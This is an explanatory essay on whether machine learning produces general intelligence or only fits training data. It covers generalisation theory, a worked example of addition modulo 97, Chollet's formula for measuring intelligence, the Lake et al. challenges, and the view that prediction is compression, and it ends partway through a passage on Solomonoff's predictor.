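# General Intelligence and Statistical Learning: Do Machines Acquire New Structures or Fit Their Training Data?

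## What it means to learn a structure

General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of tasks. Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn their behaviour from examples instead of following a programmer's instructions. Almost every prominent AI system of the 2020s comes from machine learning, but researchers disagree about whether it can produce general intelligence. Some hold that machine learning only fits the particular regularities in its examples, whereas general intelligence is the ability to quickly learn any regularity a mind encounters. Others expect that fitting enough varied examples will produce that ability. Still others deny that any intelligence is general, including people's.

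The distinction between narrow and general ability predates current AI systems. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate it with animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, and neither can learn the other's skill, but a human who watches them can learn to design both. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was similarly narrow and could not even play checkers. Bostrom and Yudkowsky leave open whether human intelligence is truly general, since people are better at some mental tasks than at others, and claim only that it applies far more widely than any other animal's. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, similarly argues that human intelligence is not universal, since people cannot learn to play chess as well as the best programs do, but that generality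 comes in degrees and Deep Blue had very little of it.

Unlike the bee and the beaver, the human in the example has to learn how to build a hive or a dam. It therefore helps to know what learning is in a machine.

### How statistical learning works

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of a shopper to explain the standard theory. The shopper wants to tell good mangoes from bad ones by colour and softness. Colour runs from 0 (dark green) to 1 (dark brown) and softness from 0 (rock hard) to 1 (mushy), so every mango is a point in a square. The shopper buys a few, eats them and labels each point good or bad.

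The theory rests on one large assumption: the mangoes already eaten and the mangoes still to come are independent draws from a single, unknown probability distribution. This is the training distribution. The learner also needs a loss, a number for how wrong an answer is. The simplest loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and its average over the sample $S$ is the empirical error of a candidate function $h$:

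$$L_S(h) = \frac{\text{mistakes that } h \text{ makes on } S}{\text{number of examples in } S}$$

What the shopper cares about is the true risk, the probability of a mistake on a fresh mango from the same distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(h) = \text{probability that } h \text{ mislabels a new draw from } \mathcal{D}$$

Nobody can calculate the true risk, because nobody knows $\mathcal{D}$. So the learner searches a class of functions for one with a low empirical error, in the hope that its true risk is also low. For mangoes, the class might be all straight lines across the square, with "good" on one side. In a neural network, each setting of the weights (the adjustable numbers on its connections) gives a different function, and an algorithm called gradient descent searches through these settings. It calculates which way to change each weight to lower the loss, moves each one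 a small step that way, and repeats.

The last step is to test the model on held-out examples, which come from the same distribution but played no part in the search. The model's error rate on these examples is a direct estimate of its true risk. With 10,000 examples, the estimate is usually within one percentage point of the true value. The generalisation gap is the difference between training error and true risk. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), this gap is the only remaining concern once the search has made the training error small.

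That is correct as long as the mangoes keep coming from the same place. Some varieties, such as Keitt, stay green when ripe, so a shopper who has learned to reject green mangoes will reject ripe fruit at a stall that sells those varieties.

A finite sample always leaves the choice of function open. Infinitely many curves separate the good mangoes eaten so far from the bad ones, and they classify untried mangoes differently. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over another when both fit the data. Searching only among straight lines is a strong bias that is easy to state. The bias of a large neural network is much harder to specify. Its class of functions is so flexible that the classical guarantees, which require limited flexibility, give no useful bound on its error. Yet such networks can fit their training data perfectly and still do well on held-out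 examples. A popular explanation is that training favours simple functions, but Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects the properties researchers call "simple" in these networks with good generalisation.

Out-of-distribution generalisation is correct performance on cases that the training distribution makes very unlikely or impossible. The held-out test provides no evidence about it. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) treat a held-out score as a guarantee only for future data from the training distribution, and they use a simulated epidemic to show what can go wrong outside it. In the standard model, infections at first grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the reciprocal of the average length of an infection. Early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference.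 It is 0.2 a day both for a disease with a transmission rate of 0.3 a day and ten-day infections and for one with a rate of 1.2 a day and one-day infections, so their early counts look the same. But the model predicts that the ten-day disease will peak with 30% of the population infected at once, and the one-day disease with about 1.5%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data, they got curves that matched the observed cases identically but had peaks orders of magnitude apart.

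They found the same looseness in real genetic data. They built a thousand predictors of the pressure inside the eye, each from a different choice among nearly interchangeable genetic markers, and all thousand did about equally well on held-out people from the mainly British training population. A predictor's performance on that group was only weakly related to its performance on a "non-British" group (rank correlation 0.135). A good score outside the training distribution is not conclusive either, because a model can get one by accident, as *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) warns.

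### Addition modulo 97

A structure is a regularity that takes less room to state than the data it accounts for, such as a rule, a grammar, a map or a physical law. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) formalizes this idea using the model that gives the shortest description of the data, among those that an observer with limited computing power could use. The information in that model measures the structure, and whatever the model doesn't predict is randomness for that observer.

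Addition modulo 97 is a good small example, and it works like arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours. The inputs are two whole numbers from 0 to 96, and the answer is their sum, minus 97 if the sum is 97 or more. So 60 + 50 gives 13. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 pairs and 97 possible answers. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on this operation and others like it, with each number given as a bare symbol. Nothing about the symbol for 60 shows that it is one more than 59, so a learner can discover this only from how the symbols combine.

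Suppose a learner sees a random 60% of the pairs (5,645) and has to answer the other 3,764. It could fit the training data by storing it in a lookup table. It would then get every pair it has seen right, but it could only guess on the rest. About 1 in 97 guesses would be correct, or about 39 in total. The rule gets every pair right, seen or unseen. Written as code, the rule is `(a+b)%97`, which is eight characters, or 64 bits. A key that maps symbols to numbers adds about 640 bits. The lookup table needs about 37,000 bits for the answers alone.

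Other learners fit the same data. A lookup table might ignore order and give 50 + 60 the answer it has stored for 60 + 50. A rule might treat the modulus as a variable that is always 97 in this data. The last column of the table shows what happens when the clock changes to 101 hours and the numbers to add still run from 0 to 96. The first three learners carry on as before, and the variable rule receives the new modulus.

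| Learner | Seen pairs | Unseen pairs | Modulus 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 100% | 1% | 31% |
| Lookup table that ignores order | 100% | 60% | 42% |
| Rule with 97 built in | 100% | 100% | 51% |
| Rule with a variable modulus | 100% | 100% | 100% |

We cannot distinguish the four by their performance on the training data. Their scores on the unseen pairs help, but a score of 60% might look like half-learned arithmetic even though it requires no arithmetic. Something similar seems to happen in practice. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained a network on 20% of the pairs. The network adds its two inputs together at the outset, so it cannot register their order. For thousands of training steps before it learned the rule, it got 19.9% of the unseen pairs right. Manir and Rupa call this near chance, but chance is 1%. A more likely explanation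 is that about a fifth of the unseen pairs were training pairs in reverse order. If so, the network got those pairs right because of an inductive bias built into its design.

Held-out pairs from a random split still belong to the training distribution. A rule with 97 built in is correct on all of them, so no amount of modulo-97 data can expose its weakness. Testing the rule with modulus 101, which is outside that distribution, shows that it is correct only for the 4,753 pairs whose sum is below 97, because neither modulus changes those sums.

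A learner that has the rule with a variable modulus can work out a new modulus from one example, without being told that it has changed. If 60 + 50 now gives 9, the modulus divides 110 − 9 = 101, and because 101 is prime, the modulus is 101. A learner that starts again from nothing needs far more examples. Manir and Rupa's network had 1,882 pairs to learn from.

Trained networks do learn rules that hold throughout their training data but fail beyond it. The models in *It Ain't That Bad* (2023) learned to add numbers of up to three digits. Given longer numbers, they ignored all but the last three digits, treating 1,234 + 1,111 as 234 + 111. Although this rule isn't addition, it is a structure by any reasonable definition, and it is more compact than a table of sums.

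### Where a language model can learn

In pretraining, a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents) reads a huge amount of text and predicts each next token, a word or piece of a word, from the ones before it. The loss is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi's written debate with Abram, Abram describes how developers then added training on human judgements of which answers are better, and later reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as a sum with a known result. For these tasks, the model writes out long chains of reasoning, the developers keep those that end in a right answer, and further training makes the model reason more like that in general.

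All this makes the training distribution hard to describe. It covers a large part of what people have written, plus much text that models generated during training. Anyone can say which cases lie outside the training distribution for addition modulo 97, but even a language model's developers may struggle to tell whether a given puzzle is unlikely under its training distribution or only looks unusual to them. This uncertainty underlies many disputes about what these models can do.

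The most familiar kind of learning changes a model's weights during training, and the weights usually stay fixed once the model is in use. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples or instructions in the prompt, with no change to the weights. For example, a prompt might give ten solved sums in clock arithmetic without stating the size of the clock, and the model might then get an eleventh right. Whether this counts as learning is disputed. Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* compares a trained model to a static database and argues that the prompt only retrieves a small program that the model memorised in training.

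Learning can also change a network's weights at test time. In test-time training, the system runs some steps of gradient descent on the few worked examples that come with the test task, answers the question, and can then go back to its old weights. The separation between training and use, which the textbook account takes for granted, is therefore a design choice.

### Width, reach and speed

Arguments about whether machines are "general" often conflate how many things a system can do, how well its skills extend to new cases, and how quickly it learns new skills. In the clock example, a system can be strong in one of these and weak in another. A system with fifty lookup tables for fifty different moduli can do many tasks, but it can't handle any case missing from its tables. The rule with 97 built in handles every case of a single task, but it doesn't help the system learn the next one.

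Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, distinguishes three degrees of generalisation. Local generalisation handles new points from a known distribution, such as unseen photographs of cats and dogs. Broad generalisation handles a whole category of tasks, including situations the designers did not foresee; Chollet's example is a robot that can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Extreme generalisation handles entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met before. Chollet also asks whether a skill comes from the system or from its programmer's knowledge. A program hand-written as `(a+b)%97` answers all 9,409 pairs but has generalised nothing, because it faced no uncertainty.

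In people, skill at a hard task is good evidence of an ability to learn. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it with abilities that they could also have used to learn many other things. Chollet argues that this inference fails for a machine that acquired its skill another way, as Deep Blue did. Adding more tasks to a test does not solve the problem, he argues, if developers know the tasks in advance and can prepare a system for each.

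Speed is the hardest of the three to measure fairly, since a learner may look fast only because of what it already knew. The learner that worked out 101 from a single sum already had the idea of a modulus, and a fair comparison with the network that needed 1,882 pairs has to account for that. Chollet's definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency is meant to adjust for such prior knowledge.

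## The view that general intelligence differs in kind from fitting data

Chollet, who was at Google when he proposed his definition of intelligence, bases his case for this view on the fact that a developer can raise a system's score on a task without improving its ability to deal with anything else. The developer can write knowledge of the task into the program, as Deep Blue's engineers did for chess, or supply more training data.

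His example of gaining skill from data is a hash table, which stores answers and looks them up. If the table responds to an unfamiliar input with the answer stored for the most similar one, it generalises a little, since inputs close to a stored one get a sensible answer. How close they have to be depends on the built-in measure of similarity, which no amount of data changes. Even so, the table could master any video game if its developers generated enough play to cover every kind of situation and stored a good move for each. The clock-arithmetic lookup table that ignores order is a small version of this system.

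In 2019 Chollet argued that deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) produces systems of this sort. OpenAI Five had just beaten top human players of the video game Dota 2 after playing the equivalent of 45,000 years of games. It could handle only a restricted version with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Once the public could play against it, players who weren't champions needed only days to find strategies that reliably beat it. Chollet concludes that being good at a task never proves that a system is intelligent, unless the task is learning many new skills.

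He attributes the intelligence to whatever produced the skill. An engineer who writes a program to solve one IQ-test puzzle could also solve many other puzzles that the program could not. He says the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

### New to the system or new to its developers

Chollet distinguishes local, broad and extreme generalisation. A hash table does not go beyond the local level. In 2019 he placed deep networks at that level too, and recognised only living things as examples of extreme generalisation. He uses "generality" for the human form of extreme generalisation, which covers tasks within human experience rather than every possible task.

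A case can be new to a system without being new to the people who built it. Suppose a developer studies a set of puzzles and writes rules by hand that solve them. The program was never given any of the puzzles before, so by one standard it generalises to all of them. Chollet calls this system-centric generalisation, which is what a held-out test measures. His stricter standard, developer-aware generalisation, requires cases that neither the system nor its developers have encountered. It treats the developers as part of the system. For people, evolution plays the role of the developers, and people also meet the stricter standard because they cope with situations that none of their ancestors faced.

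The stricter standard is hard to apply to language models because their developers keep correcting their failures. According to *Deep Learning with Python*, more than 25,000 people work full-time reviewing these failures and writing better answers for training. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT would answer that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers. It was repeating the answer to a trick question, common on the internet, that compares one kilo of each. Developers then fixed this prompt as a special case, so a correct answer afterwards is weak evidence that the model can compare weights.

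### Chollet's formula

In the formal version, a learning system produces a skill program, which then performs the task. If the system is an algorithm that trains neural networks to play games, the skill program is the finished network for one game. Training consists of situations, the program's responses, and feedback on those responses. A particular sequence of these is called a curriculum. An evaluation then runs the final skill program on a separate series of situations.

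Everything else rests on Kolmogorov complexity, written $H(s)$: the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object $s$. $H(s \mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $s$ when it gets $x$ for free. Let $S$ be the shortest skill program that reaches the required level of skill in the evaluation, and let $A$ be the learning system before training. The system's priors are the share of the solution that it starts with:

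$$P = \frac{H(S) - H(S \mid A)}{H(S)}$$

Experience adds up what the training data offered at each step. $A_t$ is the system at step $t$ and $d_t$ is the data it receives then:

$$E = \frac{1}{H(S)} \sum_t \big[ H(S \mid A_t) - H(S \mid A_t, d_t) \big]$$

Each term measures how much a perfect learner with the system's current knowledge could learn from that step's data. Repeated material counts again only if the system hasn't absorbed it.

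Generalisation difficulty measures how far the training data falls short of giving away the solution. Let $F$ be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations. Then

$$G = \frac{H(S \mid F, A)}{H(S)}$$

is the share of the solution that is still missing from $F$ and $A$ together. (Chollet's prose describes $G$ as the share that these two explain, but the formula gives the share they leave unexplained, and only that reading fits the rest of his argument.)

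His illustration uses labelled points on a line. The point at −0.75 is false and the point at 0.15 is true, and one of the shortest programs that fit both is "true if $x$ is above 0". That program then mislabels a third point, at −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stored both original points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right. The shortest account of past data can therefore leave out something that later matters.

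The intelligence of a system is then

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T \,\in\, \text{scope}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\, \frac{G}{P + E} \right]$$

The scope is the set of tasks that the evaluator values and that the system can learn to the required level. For each task $T$, $\theta_T$ is the required skill level and $\omega_T$ is the value the evaluator places on reaching it. The sum runs over the curricula $C$ that bring the system to that level, each weighted by its probability $p_C$, so a system that reaches the level only some of the time loses part of its score. Chollet summarizes intelligence as the rate at which a learner converts what it knows and what it experiences into new skills at tasks that are worth learning and involve some uncertainty.

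Suppose we apply the formula to a single task whose solution is 1,000 bits long. Two systems each start with 200 of those bits, so $P$ is 0.2 for both. Let $G$ be 0.5 for both. The other 800 bits come in ten lessons of 80 bits, and the curriculum goes through all ten lessons ten times.

The fast learner absorbs each lesson the first time, so it receives 800 bits of useful information in the first round and nothing new in the other nine. Its $E$ is 0.8. The slow learner absorbs only 8 bits each time it meets a lesson. For this learner, the first round contains 800 bits of useful information, the second 720, and so on down to 80 in the tenth. The total is 4,400 bits, so its $E$ is 4.4. Both learners finish with the same skill program, so no test of skill could distinguish them.

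| System | $P$ | $E$ | $G$ | $G/(P+E)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 4.4 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| Program with the solution built in | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast learner trained on every test case | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

A program can get its skill from priors, by having the solution built in, or from data, by training on every test case. Either way, it scores zero for intelligence because nothing about the test was uncertain.

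When a learner in clock arithmetic has seen 5,645 of the 9,409 pairs, the shortest program that fits them is almost certainly the rule for addition modulo 97. That rule also gets every unseen pair right, so $G$ is about zero, and a network that worked out the rule from bare symbols would get no credit for it. Chollet accepts the principle. He says that a task did not involve generalisation if the simplest behaviour that worked in training still works in the test. But finding the simplest rule behind a mass of data can be very hard, and it is much of what a scientist does in looking for a law of nature. The formula does not account for this difficulty, because Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a program and not the work needed to find it. Switching to a clock with 101 hours makes $G$ positive, but only slightly, since the old rule needs an edit of a few characters.

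### A measure that nobody can calculate

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object. If one could, a short program could use it to search for the first string with a complexity above a million bits and then print that string. The string would then have a description shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. The length of any program that produces an object is an upper limit on the object's complexity. That doesn't help much here, because $P$ and $E$ are built from differences between complexities, and upper limits on two numbers put no limit on their difference.

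$H$ also depends on the programming language. Changing the language alters $H$ by at most a fixed amount, whatever the object. That amount hardly matters for a program of a billion bits, but it could be much larger than the 64 bits of the rule for clock arithmetic.

So nobody can work out $I$ for a person or a language model, and the definition alone is not enough to determine which of them is more intelligent. Chollet suggests that researchers use a computable approximation, but they would then have to agree on how to estimate what a system already knows, which is part of the dispute. Their choice could make a large difference to a language model's score. If an evaluator treats what the model learned in pretraining as priors, it can add at most 1 to the denominator, however much text the model read, but there is no upper limit if the evaluator treats it as experience, as the slow learner's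 4.4 shows.

For practical purposes, Chollet recommends a simpler comparison. The tester chooses tasks that both systems can learn, makes sure that the systems start with similar priors, and sees which needs less experience to reach a fixed level of skill. He designed his ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, to require only the grasp of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that people seem to be born with. A language model trained on a large part of what people have written doesn't start with similar priors to a person's, so comparing the two breaks one of Chollet's conditions. The formula is most useful as a list of what a fair comparison has to hold fixed, and Chollet never presented it as the one true definition of intelligence.

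### Pattern recognition and model-building

Three years before Chollet's paper, the cognitive scientists Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) made a related distinction in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. They contrasted two accounts of the purpose of learning, pattern recognition and model-building. In pattern recognition, the learner looks for features that predict a label or a score. In model-building, it works out what causes what, and can then use its model to explain what it sees, imagine what might have happened instead and plan. Lake and colleagues held that human thought is fundamentally model-building, and that the large networks of the time mostly recognized patterns.

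Lake and colleagues offered two challenges, both now mainly of historical interest as tests of machines. The first was handwriting. Networks could already read handwritten digits almost as accurately as people, with an error rate of 0.2%, but they learned from 6,000 examples of each digit. A person who sees one example of an unfamiliar character can recognise it in other people's handwriting, write new versions of it and break it into strokes. After seeing a few related characters, the person can also invent others in the same style. Lake and colleagues take this to show that the person has learned a concept, and that all of these abilities come with it. Some of them had written a program that represented each character as a series of pen strokes, which made progress on the challenge but did not match the full human ability.

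The second challenge was Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes and must get inside before time runs out. In 2015, the Deep Q-Network (DQN) learned 49 Atari games from the screen's pixels and the score, and reached human level or better on 29 of them, but not on Frostbite. After 924 hours of play, it scored less than a tenth as much as a professional gamer who had practised for about two hours. Later versions reached 83% and 96% of the professional's score, but they learned slowly. One was barely better than random play after two hours and had reached 46% after 231 hours. Two of the paper's authors watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched or beat the professional's average within 20 minutes of practice.

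Lake and colleagues put as much weight on what people can do with the game once they know it. Someone who understands Frostbite can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, die as fast as possible, or beat a friend only narrowly to avoid embarrassing them. The DQN would have needed retraining for each of these goals. Even changing the colours of the objects would have ruined its play.

A reviewer of the paper objected that the comparison was unfair. An adult comes to Frostbite after years of dealing with objects, animals and other games, while the DQN started from nothing, so the two were not really doing the same task. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said the objection restated their own point: "People never start completely from scratch". This is a good answer if the aim is to build machines that learn like people. But it also means that the 924 hours do not show that the human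 learns better, rather than just starting with more knowledge. By Chollet's standards, the comparison fails to control for priors.

The same objection now works in reverse, because a language model is trained on text about more games than any person has read about. If the model learns a new game slowly, a lack of prior knowledge is a poor explanation.

### Copied ideas and original ones

In the debate with Abram, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about the risk that AI poses to human survival, bases the difference on whether a mind originates its ideas or copies them. A mind can originate an idea that someone else had first, as long as it got there on its own. He thinks children learn mostly this way, forming the concept of a chair largely by themselves and then attaching the word "chair" to it. A language model, by contrast, learns from sentences about chairs written by people who already had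 the concept. Tsvi says that when people ask whether a system is generally intelligent, they are asking about "the ability to originarily gain ideas". This ability is close to what psychologists call concept formation.

In an earlier post, *Structure, creativity, and novelty* (tsvibt, 2022), he called what a mind gains "structure", meaning whatever a mind consists of or takes part in when it understands something. This is much broader than a regularity in data. It includes concepts, skills, goals, memories and plans, all of which he calls elements. He defines creativity as a mind's own process of making elements, and calls an element novel if it is new to that mind.

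The essay groups ways of comparing structures under three themes: how compactly a structure accounts for data (compression), how much someone can describe or compute with it, and how much follows from it logically. Compression is the one that fits clock arithmetic. Two structures can be similar by one of these measures and differ by another. For example, the rule with a variable modulus is about as long as the rule with 97 built in, but it covers clocks of every size.

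The essay also makes the line between originating and copying less sharp than the chair example suggests. In it, tsvibt says that most learning is only somewhat creative and includes a lot of copying from other minds. According to tsvibt, new elements can emerge from gradient descent, and evolution and automated proof search count as creative even though neither is a mind. If so, nothing in principle stops a network from originating an idea. A network that learns addition modulo 97 from bare symbols has copied the answers but was not given the rule. The chair example also mixes originating and copying, because which objects count as chairs is partly a matter of convention, and a child has to learn from other people that a stool isn't one.

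Tsvi therefore needs evidence that existing systems originate few ideas, or only weak ones. In the debate, Tsvi gives three reasons to doubt that these systems have the makings of a strong mind: they do badly on truly novel tasks, they need far more data than people do, and they do much less with their knowledge than a person would. A language model contains more knowledge of law, medicine and mathematics than any one person has ever had. Someone with all that knowledge could presumably combine it in ways that would astonish specialists. When a model fails at things such a person would find easy, its abilities must follow a different pattern from human ones. Abram agrees that all three are real weaknesses of current models but doubts that they are fundamental.

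These reasons rest on Tsvi's view that a strong mind depends on many separate ideas about how to learn and think. Evolution found these ideas through a vast search that tested each design by how well the resulting animals developed. He thinks human researchers have few such ideas, and none that are very impressive. On this view, the weaknesses of current models come from missing parts, so more training of the same sort would not remove them.

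Tsvi once suggested testing this directly by training a language model on text with every mention of angular momentum removed, but with momentum and rotation left in. Angular momentum stays constant when a spinning skater pulls in their arms and speeds up. For a single particle, it is the cross product of the position vector $\mathbf{r}$ and the momentum vector $\mathbf{p}$, written $\mathbf{r} \times \mathbf{p}$. The experimenters would then give the model some examples and time to think, and ask it questions about angular momentum. Correct answers would have surprised and impressed him. He was much less interested in whether a model could learn a category such as "red and smaller than a microwave" from a list of its members, which he guessed models could already do.

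Someone replied that a reasoning model would probably notice that $\mathbf{r} \times \mathbf{p}$ kept coming up in the problems. Tsvi then decided that the proposal was underspecified, because he could not say whether the cross product should be removed too. Physicists had worked on angular momentum in detail long before anyone wrote down the cross product explicitly. Leaving it in would give the model a large part of the answer, but removing it would mean removing a good deal of other physics and mathematics as well. He came to think that most concepts are hard to remove cleanly because they are spread across many related ideas and a long history.

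The example also raises a harder problem for his view. Angular momentum is a combination of familiar things, just as "red and smaller than a microwave" is, but $\mathbf{r} \times \mathbf{p}$ was worth having, and somebody had to pick it out from an enormous number of combinations that weren't. If originating concepts consists of searching combinations well, then a system can be better or worse at it.

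### A difference in kind or of degree

Chollet's definition treats general intelligence as a matter of degree. He says it is a spectrum and not "a binary property", and his formula puts every system on one scale. In the example above, the two learners differ only in score, with the fast one scoring 4.6 times as high as the slow one. The claim that general intelligence differs in kind from fitting data comes from his account of deep learning. He thinks that a deep network, like the hash table, can handle only a fixed range of cases, and that more data fills in that range but doesn't help with cases outside it.

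Chollet's *Deep Learning with Python* gives the strongest version of this view. It argues that a trained network is a curve fitted to data and can only interpolate between its training examples. The network transforms its input through a chain of smooth geometric steps, which suits recognizing images but not step-by-step procedures such as carrying digits in addition. Chollet says that he began pointing out these problems in 2017, and that models four or five orders of magnitude larger have made no progress on them. This is a serious argument because a mere difference of degree should shrink as models grow.

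The argument about smooth curves is weaker than it looks because it applies only to a single pass through a network. A model that writes out its reasoning runs the network again for every token, with its earlier output as input, so it can add two long numbers one column at a time. It can also write a program and run it. The textbook says that language models add numbers correctly only about 70% of the time, but it excludes models that use Python to do the sum. Leaving them out is reasonable for a claim about networks, but much less so for a claim about what AI systems can do. The network itself also changes during test-time training. None of this proves that the systems reach far beyond their training data, but it does mean that nobody can rule that out just from the kind of mathematical object a network is.

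Chollet wrote in his textbook that language models are "helpless" when a problem has no direct equivalent in their training data, however simple it is. Models have since solved many of his ARC puzzles, and AI systems have proved mathematical results that nobody had proved before. Chollet could reply that these problems did have equivalents in the training data. But that is hard to check for a large model, and if every success counts as proof that the problem was familiar, no result could count against the theory. The theory is testable only if it identifies which problems are novel before models attempt them.

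Chollet's favourite contrast between networks and people has a different fault, in that it ignores what people already know. He says engineers would need tens of thousands or even millions of trial launches to train a network to land a rocket on the Moon, whereas people can work out the physics and succeed in one or a few. But those people learned the physics from books that record centuries of observation and argument. In Chollet's formula that knowledge would count towards $P$ or $E$, and the network in his example has none of it.

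One of the clearest signs of a difference in kind in Lake and colleagues' paper was that the DQN could not take up a new goal without retraining. This sign has also weakened, because a language model takes up a new goal from a sentence in its prompt, such as a request to lose on purpose. How well it then pursues the goal is a question of degree.

Tsvi's position has moved a little in this direction. He now thinks it plausible that AI systems will form concepts in a partial, impoverished way. A model would change his mind if it produced new concepts about as good as a human scientist's, at about the same rate, in a field that needs them. Quality and rate are matters of degree, but he can still hold that machines and people differ in kind in how they form concepts, since two quite different mechanisms can produce some of the same results.

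Similar doubts persisted despite the rapid progress of 2026. That August, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discussed in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* why AI doesn't "think" or "reason" as people do.

The two readings lead to different predictions about how more training data affects performance. If networks are like the hash table, their performance on a problem will improve only when the new data includes something close to that problem. If the difference is one of degree, training on a wide enough variety of data should also improve performance on problems unlike any in that data.

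## The view that prediction at scale produces general learning

Many researchers expect variety to help in this way. The blogger Scott Alexander argues informally for this in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). Mental skills tend to go together. Scores on the verbal and maths parts of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, correlate at 0.72, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-2 on both. He thinks a bigger network with more training data will improve at a very wide range of tasks at once. He adds that this approach has repeatedly outperformed programs that experts built around their own understanding of language or vision.

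*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites a 2000 experiment in which researchers rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. That part developed the features of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though not as well as usual. This suggests that much of the brain runs one general learning method and gets its skills from its input.

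Neither case shows that language models have such a method. A hash table with more entries about everything would also improve at everything, and the ferrets' brains did not learn by gradient descent on text. Proponents of the view need a reason to think that varied data gives a network more than extra entries.

In *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical argument for this view. Predicting data well is the same as compressing it well, and the best way to compress data is usually to find the process that produced it. If the data comes from many processes, a network predicts best by learning a general method for inferring from the first part of a sequence which process produced it.

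### Prediction as compression

Any model that predicts the next symbol can compress a file, through a technique called arithmetic coding. The coder starts with all the numbers between 0 and 1 and divides them among the possible first symbols in proportion to the model's probabilities. It keeps the portion for the symbol that actually comes first, divides that portion among the possible second symbols, and so on. At the end, it stores one number from the portion that remains. If the model gave the actual symbols probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, that portion is 1/16 wide, and it takes about 4 bits to pick it out. In general, the length in bits is about

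$$-\log_2 p(x_1) - \log_2 p(x_2 \mid x_1) - \log_2 p(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2) - \dots$$

This sum is also the loss developers minimise in pretraining, as Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) point out in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. Pretraining a language model is therefore a search for a good compressor of text.

Clock arithmetic illustrates what such a search favours. Suppose the file contains the answers to all 9,409 sums modulo 97, in an order that the receiver knows. A program that always assigns each possible answer a probability of 1/97 needs 6.6 bits per answer, or about 62,000 bits in total. A program that does this for the first 1,882 answers and then learns the rule needs only about 12,400 bits. The sender doesn't have to transmit the rule, because the receiver can run the same learning program on the answers decoded so far. The sooner the program learns the rule, the shorter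 the compressed file, so the file's length also measures how fast the program learns.

Some data is hard to compress without finding the rule that generates it. Counting common digits and repeated strings reveals no pattern in the digits of π, but a short program can calculate as many of them as anyone wants. Ordinary text has plenty of simpler regularities, and neural networks are good at exploiting those too. The Hutter Prize rewards people for compressing a gigabyte of Wikipedia with limited computing power, and *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) reports that the leading entry combines the predictions of several neural networks.

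### Why variety might produce a general method

A network can be trained on sequences of coin flips, each from a coin with a different bias. Memorising one coin's bias does not help predict the next coin's flips. If every bias is equally likely, the best prediction after $h$ heads in $n$ flips is that the next flip will be heads with probability $(h+1)/(n+2)$. After seven heads in eight flips, that is 0.8. A network with fixed weights can match this only by doing an equivalent calculation, so it has to learn about each new coin from that coin's earlier flips.

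The same reasoning applies to any collection of processes. Let $w_\nu$ be the share of training sequences that come from process $\nu$, and let $\nu(x)$ be the probability that this process produces the sequence $x$. The predictor with the lowest possible average loss is the mixture

$$\xi(x) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(x)$$

The best possible predictor for sequences drawn from a collection of processes averages the predictions of every process, giving more weight to those that are common and that fit the sequence so far. A network that reaches the minimum loss must make the same predictions, and Genewein and colleagues use this to explain in-context learning. They review experiments in which networks' predictions came very close to this exact weighted average, including on coins whose bias changed without warning.

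These tests used sequences like those in training. When the researchers lengthened the sequences from 256 symbols to 1,024, transformers (the type of network behind most language models) failed badly, whereas the exact method works at any length. Genewein and colleagues accept that their theory guarantees nothing outside the training distribution. They hope that a wide enough distribution will leave little outside it.

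### Solomonoff's predictor

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described a predictor for the widest mixture imaginable, one that includes every possible computer program. Suppose someone writes a program by flipping a coin for each bit. A particular program $p$ that is $\ell(p)$ bits long then comes up with probability $2^{-\ell(p)}$. Solomonoff's $M(x)$ is the probability that the output of such a program begins with $x$:

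$$M(x) = \sum_{p \text{ whose output begins with } x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

To predict the next bit, the predictor takes the values of $M$ for the sequence so far followed by 0 and for the same sequence followed by 1, then scales them to add up to 1. Programs that disagree with the data are excluded, and a remaining 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of a remaining 20-bit one.

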